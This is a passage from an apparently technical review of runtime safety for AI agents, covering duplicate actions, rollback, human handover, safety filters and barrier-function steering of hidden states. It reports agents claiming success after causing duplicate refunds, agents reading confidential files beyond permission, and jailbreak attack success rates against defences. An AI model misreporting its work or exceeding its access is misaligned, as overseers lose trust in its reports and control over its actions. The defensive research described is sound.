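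Capable models with clear instructions usually handle a lost confirmation well, which is the simplest kind of uncertainty. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on 12 kinds of fault. When a confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked the records before trying again. But when the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases. Agents of all kinds reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had caused a duplicate.

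Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a refund request times out. It may be lost or only slow, and the payment records look the same in both cases until a slow request arrives. An agent that always completes the refund when the request was lost must eventually resend it. The agent will therefore also resend the request when the original is slow enough, and the customer will get two refunds.

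Waiting helps if the delay has a known limit. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait before checking gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged up to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84%. Idempotency keys worked better and needed no waiting. Once every service accepted them, agents almost always used them, and the duplicate rate across the faults Li tested fell from 28% to 4%. In Sah and colleagues' tests of the two commercial models, support for keys at every service raised recovery from 33% to 97% and eliminated duplicates.

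These results suggest that the most useful fallback for payments belongs in the payment service, not in the agent. However, that fallback doesn't report the outcome to the agent. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that preventing duplicates did not resolve uncertain outcomes. Its system recorded each intended action before sending it and queried the receiving service for the result after a failure. Outcomes remained uncertain without that query.

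### Undo and rollback

If an agent has already done something wrong, the system must repair the effects as well as stop the agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides what needs repair into the agent's context, which software can always restore by deleting the later text, and the outside world, which it can restore only in part.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions by how far they can be undone. Clearing a draft is reversible and leaves no trace. A mistaken notification is compensatable, because a second message can cancel it, though the recipient has already read the first. Other actions are irreversible. The paper's design shows users which completed steps the system can restore and which it cannot, so that they don't expect an "undo" button to reverse everything. For the retailer, a changed delivery address is reversible until the parcel leaves, a wrong refund is compensatable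 if the bank allows a correction, and a leaked home address is irreversible.

Database engineers have long handled multi-step work with sagas, sequences in which each step has a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that use sagas. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate agent can reverse. POLAR works out the recovery sequence before the action and shows it to the person who must approve it. This seems the most useful of the three for that person, who can see that an action cannot be undone before deciding whether to allow it.

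Few systems have a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found one in 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only restore a stored fact. Systems that can reverse their outside effects are even rarer.

Rolling an agent back to an earlier point often would not help on its own. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using a language model to label where each error began and what happened to it. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never removed the error completely. They typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. The labels suggest that a rollback would have been enough in 35 runs, while in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated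 it. These figures are rough because no person has checked the labels and nobody has rerun the tasks with a rollback.

*AgentRewind* (2026) addresses the repetition of failed attempts by restoring the agent's context and working environment together, while keeping a record of what failed so the agent can try something else. This works for files and programs inside a controlled environment, but it can't undo a sent email.

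Rollback can also create hazards. If software restores an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. The model may word the second request slightly differently, so the payment service treats it as new. Wang and colleagues describe a study of five agent frameworks in which rollback led to a double payment, unauthorised forwarding of email and a bypassed malware check. A safer design keeps a log of outside effects that rollback does not erase. A system called Cordon instead holds outgoing actions in a queue and releases them only after checking their combined effect. As with held-back calls in formal monitoring, this fails if the agent needs the result of one action to choose the next.

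### Handing over to a person

A person can use judgement that no script contains, and many companies already rely on that judgement. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Li's experiments provide some evidence that handing over to a human operator can work better than relying on an unreliable check. When a result was uncertain on a simulated service with no way to look up past actions, the strongest models consulted an operator in 87% of cases and caused duplicates in 13%. On services that offered a lookup, they relied on it and caused duplicates in about 30% of cases, because the lookup did not show requests that were still in transit. But the simulated operator could see exactly what had happened and replied after 15 minutes, and the retailer's night staff might not have the access or the time to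 do the same.

People also find it hard to take over unfamiliar work. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. A reviewer who already receives many false alarms is even less likely to investigate. A useful handover would therefore show the reviewer which actions are complete, which are uncertain, and what the failed check was meant to detect.

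Somebody also has to decide what the system does while the customer waits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists rollback among six ways to interrupt an agent, including pausing, deferring and escalating to a person. In its design, a deferred decision that times out can trigger a rollback. That is sensible for a refund in a queue but not for the sparking kettle, where the system should send the safety warning first and bring in a person afterwards. Because the right default for an unanswered request depends on the hazard, the hazard analysis should specify it.

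### Safety filters and the safety value

All these fallbacks depend on the monitor acting early enough. Control theory defines "early enough" exactly through the safety filter, which combines a monitor, a fallback and a switching rule. Pandya and colleagues adapt the theory to language-model agents.

The method starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure. The margin is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. For a car, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a shopping agent with a budget, it can be the budget minus the total price of the cart.

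The safety value describes the best that any policy could still achieve. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. If z stands for the agent's information about its situation, then

V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over future times t of ℓ(sₜ) ]

For each policy, the formula finds the margin at the worst future moment, and V is that margin under the best policy. The formula takes the minimum because a total or average would let good driving afterwards offset a crash. The safe set contains every situation with V(z) ≥ 0, from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. If V is negative, failure is certain whatever the agent does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

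To judge a proposed action a, the monitor uses a related quantity, Q(z, a), which is the worst future margin if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The switching rule is then

- if Q(z, a) > 0, carry out a;
- otherwise, carry out the action with the highest Q.

A filter with exact values would leave the agent alone unless its next action would make failure unavoidable.

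In one of Pandya and colleagues' tests, a cart holds seven items costing $469.89 in total, and the budget is $50. The agent can remove at most five items before checkout, so it will pay for at least two. Since the cart starts over budget, only the margin at checkout counts. The two cheapest items cost $14.47 and $16.99, or $31.46 together, so the safety value at the start is $18.54. The table shows the choices of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in the run that Pandya and colleagues illustrate. The last two columns follow from the prices.

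| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

The third removal made failure certain, even though it lowered the total as the others did. A monitor that checked only whether each step brought the cart closer to the budget would have approved all five. A safety filter would have rejected the third removal and taken out an expensive item instead.

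Ordinary code can compute these values by sorting the prices. A car in traffic or a negotiation with a supplier may have too many possible futures to list, so researchers train a model to estimate the values.

### ReGuard

Pandya and colleagues trained such a filter, called ReGuard, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of repeated trials. ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. It reads a text description of the situation and learns to estimate Q from the margin that a simulator returns after each action. The monitor uses these estimates to check whether Q is above zero, and the fallback uses them to pick the action with the highest Q.

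The training rule is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where s′ and z′ are the next state and the agent's next information about it, and γ is a number slightly below one. The second term carries warnings backwards. If every continuation from the next state ends in a collision, the low value passes to the action that led there, then to the action before that. The factor γ makes the calculation settle on an answer, but the answer only approximates the true safety value.

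In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed among obstacles. The controller could steer left, steer right or go straight, but it could not stop the car. The next table shows how often each system reached the goal safely when it steered throughout.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
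| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

A tiny model trained on consequences did much better than far larger general-purpose models that were only given instructions, and it came within eight percentage points of a filter with perfect information. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its driving. The monitor approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback later recovered, but it also approved 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed (a true-negative rate of 56%). In Simplex terms, ReGuard overestimates the set R from which its fallback can recover, so it sometimes switches too late. Switching at a small positive value of Q instead of at zero would give earlier warnings but interrupt more harmless actions.

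The shopping test, which used only eight starting carts, provides much less evidence. ReGuard kept seven within budget and Llama-3.1-8B kept five. GPT-4o also kept seven without special training. For everyday tasks with a simple limit, a good general model or a few lines of code may do as well as a trained filter.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate collision. They paired it with a fallback that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but the combination barely improved on the unprotected agents. At constant speed, no steering command can prevent a collision that is one step away, so the monitor triggered the fallback only after the car could no longer recover. When the same monitor simply stopped the simulation instead, it had the lowest failure rate of all, but a real car has no equivalent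 way to avoid a collision. A safety score that counts stopping as success can therefore favor a system whose fallback would be unavailable in real use.

In another test, ReGuard could not steer and had to persuade a driver, played by another language model. With its advice, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct move, so this test measures persuasion and timing more than judgement. It also shows how much protection a fallback loses when it depends on someone who may not follow its advice.

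ReGuard can protect several agents without retraining. The same filter worked with three Llama models of different sizes. But it needs a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe. Simulators for driving and shopping carts exist, but the retailer would have to simulate how a customer reacts to an apology, or whether a stranger misuses an address. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure. If the retailer later decides that emails must not mention a customer's health, the trained filter won't have learned to estimate that risk.

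### Vehicles, robots and industry

This design is easiest to adopt in physical systems, because they often already have a trusted fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for vehicles and drones that use language models and similar systems to perceive and plan. The fallback might brake, hover or abort the mission. For small problems, the paper recommends that the monitor block or adjust one action and leave the capable controller in charge. The paper is a research agenda and contains no measurements of such a system.

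*GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to engineering and operations work. Language-model agents propose solutions, validated software such as a solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm forms the trusted tier, and a rules engine decides between them. This avoids the retailer's main difficulty because trusted programs exist for many engineering calculations. He and Yu's infrastructure reviewers resemble Simplex but provide weaker assurance. Their gate enforces the approval procedure exactly, but models still judge whether a change is safe, and that judgement is probabilistic.

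In chemical plants, the safest advice is often to wait, check a sensor or call a supervisor. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model advice and counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper actions. In one case, the model lacks the authority to adjust the plant, and only escalation passes. The test also specifies how far ahead to check the consequences, so an adviser cannot make a delay look safe by ignoring what happens later. It evaluates recorded advice and does not control a plant.

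*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems using Introspective LLMs* (Pazhetam, 2025) reverses the usual roles by having a language model choose the fallback for an autonomous system. Grounding the model's reasoning in prior knowledge improved its choices. Letting a model choose could help when the right fallback depends on unusual circumstances, but it gives up the main advantage of Simplex because the trusted component is again a language model. A cautious version would let the model choose only among fallbacks that engineers have already shown to be safe in the current state.

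A fallback can also keep the vehicle safe without completing the user's task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that caused no collision but skipped a required checkpoint, entered a forbidden area or used up the trip's budget. The commands came from a rule-based planner, not a language model. A standard Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety, detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A second monitor, which checked the mission's rules against only the car's present state, detected some faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run. The completion rate stayed at 44% because this monitor often acted too late to save the mission. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command before allowing it raised the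 rate to 73%, with about five interventions per run. The retailer's agent could fail in a similar way if it broke no rule but kept asking a customer to confirm her new address until the van had left for the old one.

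## Barrier functions and reachability inside the model

ReGuard, the filter trained on driving tests, judges an action after a language model has proposed it. Other researchers apply similar theory inside the model, while it is still writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (1,536 in the small model Qwen2-1.5B) that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and an answer is a path through the space. If harmful answers pass through recognisable regions, a controller could steer the path around those regions.

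Using barrier functions and reachability analysis inside the model is the most literal way to apply control theory to language models. Some of the measured effects are large. Researchers have also proved theorems about the method, but the theorems apply to a learned score, not to harm itself.

### What a barrier function requires

Suppose a system's state x changes as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. A barrier function h(x) gives every state a number, which is zero or more in the safe region and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available input satisfies

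ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe region, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition therefore stays there. Text advances in steps, for which the condition becomes

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state), with α between 0 and 1.

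In the simplest case, the state is a single number and h equals that number. The state is 0.2 and α is 0.5, so h may fall by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in the next step. The controller proposes a move of −0.3, which would end at −0.1, outside the safe region. The filter replaces it with the closest permitted move, −0.1, and the state becomes 0.1. The next step may lower it by 0.05 and the one after by 0.025, so the state never reaches zero.

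A rule that checked only whether the next state was safe would have allowed a move of −0.2, right up to the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), a paper on robots, argues for the barrier condition instead because it prevents steps that use up most of the safety margin at once.

The condition applies only to the next step, but meeting it at every step keeps the system safe at all future steps. This is possible because the definition requires every state to have a permitted input, which engineers have to prove for their system.

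### Early filters on words

The first barrier filters for language models worked on the text. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) aimed to keep Llama 3's output positive in tone by placing a filter between the model's predictions and the choice of the next token. A sentiment classifier scores the current text, then the text with each likely token added. The barrier value is the score for "positive" minus the larger of the scores for "neutral" and "negative". The filter removes any token that would lower this value by more than a limit set by the parameter α. At α = 1, it removes only tokens that would make the text non-positive, and at α = 0, it removes any token that would lower the value at all.

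This design needs the model's token probabilities but not its hidden states, and it must run the classifier on many candidate tokens at every step. The same researchers acknowledge in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) that the classifier was trained on complete texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka present a later version that keeps a chatbot on its subject. *RBCBF* adds rollback, treating a harmful ending as the result of risk that built up over the preceding text.

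### BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier to the model's hidden states instead of its text. To train their system, BarrierSteer, the researchers took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and used nine known attack methods to get past the model's refusals. A separate classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers then recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token, about 2.75 million states per model, and gave each state the label of its whole answer.

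They next trained four small neural networks, each of which turns a hidden state into a score. Training pushes safe states towards a score of zero or more on all four networks, and unsafe states towards a negative score on at least one. These scores, b₁ to b₄, are the learned barriers. While the model writes, software merges them into one:

B(x) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κb₁(x)) + … + e^(−κb₄(x)) )

B is smooth and never exceeds the lowest of the four scores, so all four constraints hold whenever B is at least zero. The constant κ sets how closely B follows the lowest score. If two barriers score 0.1 and 0.5, κ = 100 gives a B of almost exactly 0.1. With κ = 1, B is −0.41, which counts as a violation although both constraints hold. This overcaution lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 44% at κ = 1, compared with 71% at κ = 100.

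The correction comes last. The software treats the change from the previous token's hidden state to the current one as the proposed move, u₀. If the current state violates the constraints, the software looks for the move u closest to u₀ that satisfies ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0, where ∇B points in the direction in which B rises fastest. With one merged constraint, a formula gives the answer directly:

u = u₀ + max(0, −(∇B·u₀ + αB) / ‖∇B‖²) ∇B

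The model then continues from the corrected state.

The one difference from the textbook filter is that BarrierSteer evaluates B at the proposed state and acts only if that state is unsafe. In the one-dimensional example, B would be −0.1 there, so the formula requires a move of at least +0.05 from the old state, and the state ends at 0.25 instead of 0.1. A larger α therefore strengthens the correction in BarrierSteer, whereas in an ordinary barrier filter it loosens the limit inside the safe region.

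### Attacks, side effects and speed

Tran and colleagues tested four open models on 80 harmful requests held out of training. The closest earlier method, SaP, also learns a safe region of hidden states, but it uses flat boundaries and searches for each correction step by step. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, searches for weaknesses while the defence is running.

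| Model | Nine attacks, no defence | Nine attacks, SaP | Nine attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, SaP | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

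BarrierSteer stopped almost all attacks of the kinds it was trained on. Against the adaptive attack, it did much better than SaP on three models but still failed about half the time on Gemma, where results also varied widely between training runs. The direction of the correction matters, as well as detecting when one is needed. When the researchers used the same learned barrier on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed correction, the nine attacks still succeeded 12.5% to 18.2% of the time.

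The next table gives the side effects, without and then with BarrierSteer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
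| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

General ability remained mostly intact, but Qwen lost about half its mathematical accuracy. Reducing the steering to a tenth of its strength did not help, since accuracy was still 13%. SaP caused the same drop.

The strength α also has a narrow workable range. On Ministral, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 68% and cut GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 10%. On Qwen, refusals were already at 60% with α at 0.1. Tran and colleagues say they used 0.01 for the main comparison, but its figures for the three larger models match their separate results for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma and 61% on Ministral. Anyone adopting the method would have to tune α for each model and recheck the side effects.

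BarrierSteer takes 2.4 milliseconds per correction, while SaP at its usual settings takes 191, or 79 times as long. The overall difference is smaller because corrections are only part of writing an answer. In a timed test, Qwen took 35 seconds unprotected, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

A company can also train barriers separately and merge them later. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and the disclosure of private information. Harmful answers from Qwen fell from 22.8% to 4.7% with an average single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. The 0.9% figure needs some caution because it used κ = 0.01, at which the merging formula roughly averages the scores and subtracts 264 (ln 14 divided by 0.01), so it requires very large corrections. With κ at 2 or more, where B follows the lowest score more closely, harmful answers stayed between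 7.6% and 9.0%, worse than with an average single barrier. The test counted only harmful answers, so a model that had become useless could have scored well.

### Predicting where an answer is heading

BarrierSteer reacts to the current hidden state. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) instead try to estimate how an unfinished answer will turn out. Their system, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will eventually fail. For a car approaching a wall, the tube includes every position from which the brakes can no longer stop it in time.

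Karnik and Bansal define failure with a classifier of offensive language. The margin ℓ is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, so it falls to zero when the classifier considers the two possibilities equally likely. The value of a hidden state zₜ is the lowest margin from that point to the end of the answer at time T:

V(zₜ) = min over times τ from t to T of ℓ(z_τ)

Suppose the margins over four tokens are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. V is then −0.2 from the first token onwards, so a monitor with the exact value of V would raise the alarm while the text still read normally. The safety value that Pandya and colleagues estimate assumes the safest possible actions from then on, whereas this V describes what the model will write if nobody intervenes. V has a definite value only because Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks its most likely next token. Many deployed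 models choose at random among likely tokens, so the same beginning can lead to safe or unsafe text.

Computing V exactly requires the finished answer, so a small network estimates V from the hidden state. One version of BRT-Align trains this network with a recursion like ReGuard's, but without a choice of actions, so a low margin passes backwards one token at a time. A simpler version labels every state with the margin of the finished answer.

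On Llama-2-7B, the recursive version flagged 98.5% of offensive completions but also 25% of the inoffensive ones. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and 16%. The model gave offensive completions to 14% of the prompts in the main test set. At that rate, about three in five of the recursive version's alarms would be false, and about half of the simpler version's. Both would need threshold calibration, as other learned monitors do.

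The recursive version gave its first correct alarm between the 7th and 12th token on average, depending on the model, and the simpler version between the 10th and 29th. Karnik and Bansal describe this as a warning 7 to 10 tokens ahead, but the figures measure the alarm's position in the answer, not how far it came before the offensive words.

BRT-Align can also steer. When the estimated V falls below a threshold, it tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest V. For prompts that led to offensive answers without steering, the table shows how many answers became inoffensive with it. RE-Control is an earlier method that follows the gradient of a learned value. The BRT-Align figures are for the recursive version.

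| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% |

BRT-Align was also faster, taking 0.8 to 2.4 seconds per answer compared with 3.0 to 11.7 for RE-Control, but its answers strayed further from the prompt. One steered answer from Llama-2-7B asked the reader to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The classifier counts this as a success because the sentence is inoffensive. Steering worked better in a case where a patient talked about harming himself. The unsteered model encouraged him, while the steered one asked why he wanted to do it.

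The classifier was trained on tweets and detects only offensive language. A polite reply telling the retailer's customer that a sparking kettle is normal would probably pass it. Karnik and Bansal leave other harms and attackers who adapt to the defence to later work.

### Keeping a margin from the boundary

An ordinary barrier condition keeps a system out of the unsafe region but lets it travel along the edge, where a small error can push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, designed a filter that also maintains a distance ε from the edge. It uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the barrier value h falls towards ε:

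V(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) )

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. When h is below a target level, here 0.3, the filter forces the penalty back down. The proof covers only states that start with enough clearance and are not losing it too quickly, so the guarantee excludes prompts that start too close to the edge. Attackers would presumably look for such prompts.

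Singh and colleagues simulated the filter on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with only two tokens and one attention head. Half of the 150 runs came within 0.080 of the boundary with the older barrier filter, and within 0.340 with the new one. No run crossed the boundary with either filter, but 1.3% of the runs with the new filter broke the margin that the theorem protects. This may be because the theorem assumes continuous correction, while the software corrects in steps.

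The extra distance required about 56 times as much control effort. With that distance, moderate adversarial disturbances pushed 18% of runs over the boundary, compared with 55% under the older filter. When the disturbances were twice as large, the figures were 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues write that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

### What the theorems cover

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction in *BarrierSteer* satisfies the barrier condition for B, the merged score. They describe the guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers accurately capturing the intended safety properties", which is more careful than an earlier abstract's call for "rigorous theoretical guarantees". They also state that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee. The training data cannot cover every possible answer, and the layers after layer 20 can still turn a state that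 scores as safe into harmful text.

A score can qualify as a barrier function without measuring harm well. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, whose method Singh and colleagues extend, proves that controlling the first token alone is enough to make any function that satisfies mild assumptions a control barrier function. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the result holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. This is useful because it means a controller can influence the score. But a score that rewarded insults could meet the same assumptions, and a controller using it could then keep the model's output insulting.

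The tests also do not show how well the scores measure harm, because BarrierSteer and BRT-Align each used the same classifier to label the training data and evaluate the results. If that classifier consistently misses some kind of harm, the barrier can learn to miss it too, and the test will not reveal the error.

Tran and colleagues also approximate the dynamics by setting f to zero and g to the identity, so the hidden state changes by exactly the correction applied. This is reasonable for a single edit at one layer, but the next hidden state depends on the token the model picks and on everything it has read, and the theorem does not predict that state.

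Even within one step, the theorem guarantees little at the strengths the researchers used. If a state is outside the safe region, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size. With α = 0.01, the setting for Qwen, the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per step, and halving the violation at that rate would take about 69 steps. BarrierSteer's large effect on attacks must therefore come mostly from how well the learned directions work in practice.

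Labels are another weak point, because BarrierSteer has one label per answer rather than one per token. Suppose a customer complains about a sparking kettle, and the reply begins "Thank you for getting in touch" and goes on to say that sparks are normal. The hidden states for the thanks receive the same "unsafe" label as those for the bad advice. Tran and colleagues defend this by arguing that each state also reflects the prompt, which may already indicate trouble. That is plausible for a request to build a weapon, but less so for the kettle complaint, where good and bad replies follow the same prompt and often start with the same words.

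The method also requires access to hidden states, which a retailer that rents a commercial model usually cannot read or change. A retailer that runs an open model can do both, but it would have to test its barriers after every update, because Duan found that fine-tuning often breaks probes trained on an earlier version. Tran and colleagues have tested only models of up to nine billion parameters and do not consider BarrierSteer ready for production.

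Robotics has a better way to divide the work between steering and correction. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) steers the hidden representation of a robot's plan only to get a good starting point. A separate stage then corrects the actual path against a known constraint, such as the position of an obstacle. Tool calls allow the same arrangement, but free text has no such second stage, so steering can only make bad replies less common.

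Steering can still be worthwhile because it adds little delay and, unlike blocking a reply, may leave the customer with a usable answer. A retailer with its own model could train a barrier on replies that play down electrical faults, then have people compare steered and unsteered replies to new complaints. This would give the retailer an error rate for those complaints, but it would still need the scripted warning for replies that steering failed to correct.

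## Which operational failures these methods can prevent

The retailer can be certain that its agent will not refund more than an order cost, but it can only make it less likely that the agent calls a sparking kettle normal. The second failure is more dangerous, yet extra effort would not make it as preventable as the first. A failure is easiest to prevent if it passes five tests:

1. Someone can state it precisely. "The refund exceeds the price of the order" leaves nothing to interpret, but "the reply is careless" does.
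2. It shows at an interface that the operator controls, such as a tool call or an outgoing message. The retailer has no such view of a theft at its model provider.
3. It shows before the harm occurs. Someone who reads yesterday's logs can find a leak but not stop it.
4. A safe alternative exists, so that blocking the action does not cause a different harm.
5. The check does not rely on the model's own judgement. A model that has misread a situation will probably also approve the action that follows from its misreading.

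The table applies the tests to nine failures. "Partly" means the answer depends on the case or on how engineers built the pipeline.

| Failure | Precise | Controlled interface | Before the harm | Safe alternative | Independent of the model | Realistic aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit data leaks | Yes, if labelled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prevent |
| Access beyond permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prevent |
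| Steps out of order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prevent |
| Destructive or irreversible actions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prevent most |
| Runaway loops and spending | Yes, as a limit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Cap the loss |
| Injected instructions | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Restrict their effects |
| False statements | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Prevent some |
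| Harmful advice | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Make rarer |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Restrict its effects |

In an explicit leak, the protected data itself leaves the pipeline. Software can compare the data's label with the list of recipients and send the message without the protected field. The row excludes what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of action, since explicit secrecy permits such inferences.

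Access beyond permission is even easier to prevent, because a database can deny a read no matter how the model words its request. Prevention matters because victims may never notice the access. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reports that agents under test read confidential files at several companies, none of which detected the access.

Doing steps in the right order is a safety property that a monitor can enforce from the trace. If an agent tries to skip a step, the safe alternative is to do the missing step first. Destructive actions are a little harder to define. Code can recognise a call to a deletion tool, but an agent that can run any script has many ways to destroy a file.

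A fixed limit, such as 200 calls, can stop an agent stuck in a loop even though nobody can say exactly when its search became pointless. The limit only caps the loss, because the agent will spend some money before reaching it.

Injected instructions fail the first test because the same sentence can be a command in one email and a harmless quotation in another. Their effects are often easier to define, since many attacks end in a forbidden tool call or data flow.

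Code can check some statements, such as a delivery date, against the retailer's records, or generate them from a template, but it cannot check an explanation of why a kettle hums. Detecting harmful advice usually requires a learned monitor, which may make the same mistakes as the agent or flag the advice too late.

Reckless pursuit means that an agent keeps working on its task despite signs that its actions are harmful or unauthorised. Each action may look ordinary, and the fault lies in how the model weighs the evidence. Engineers can rarely write a rule against this fault, but they can restrict what the agent can access.

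### How much of a policy ordinary code can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 rules for three agents, one serving airline customers, one operating functions in a car and one managing medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the rules, or 74%. For 88 of these, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed information-flow control or rules about the order of events.

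The share of rules that code could enforce ranged from 17 of 18 for the car to 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical figure is the least certain, because language models wrote those rules and no medical expert reviewed them. The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of topics in a conversation, and common sense. Engineers can sometimes replace a vague rule with a stricter one. For instance, if an airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, code could block the compensation tool until the customer types "compensation". But the tool would then stay blocked for a customer who asks for money to cover a hotel.

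Hong and colleagues also measured how often agents broke the enforceable rules when the rules were only in the prompt. Adding the checks made these violations impossible by construction.

| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
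| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The airline gains could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the checks made the agents less useful. When simulated users tried to get the medical agent to break a rule, violations rose to 62% of runs.

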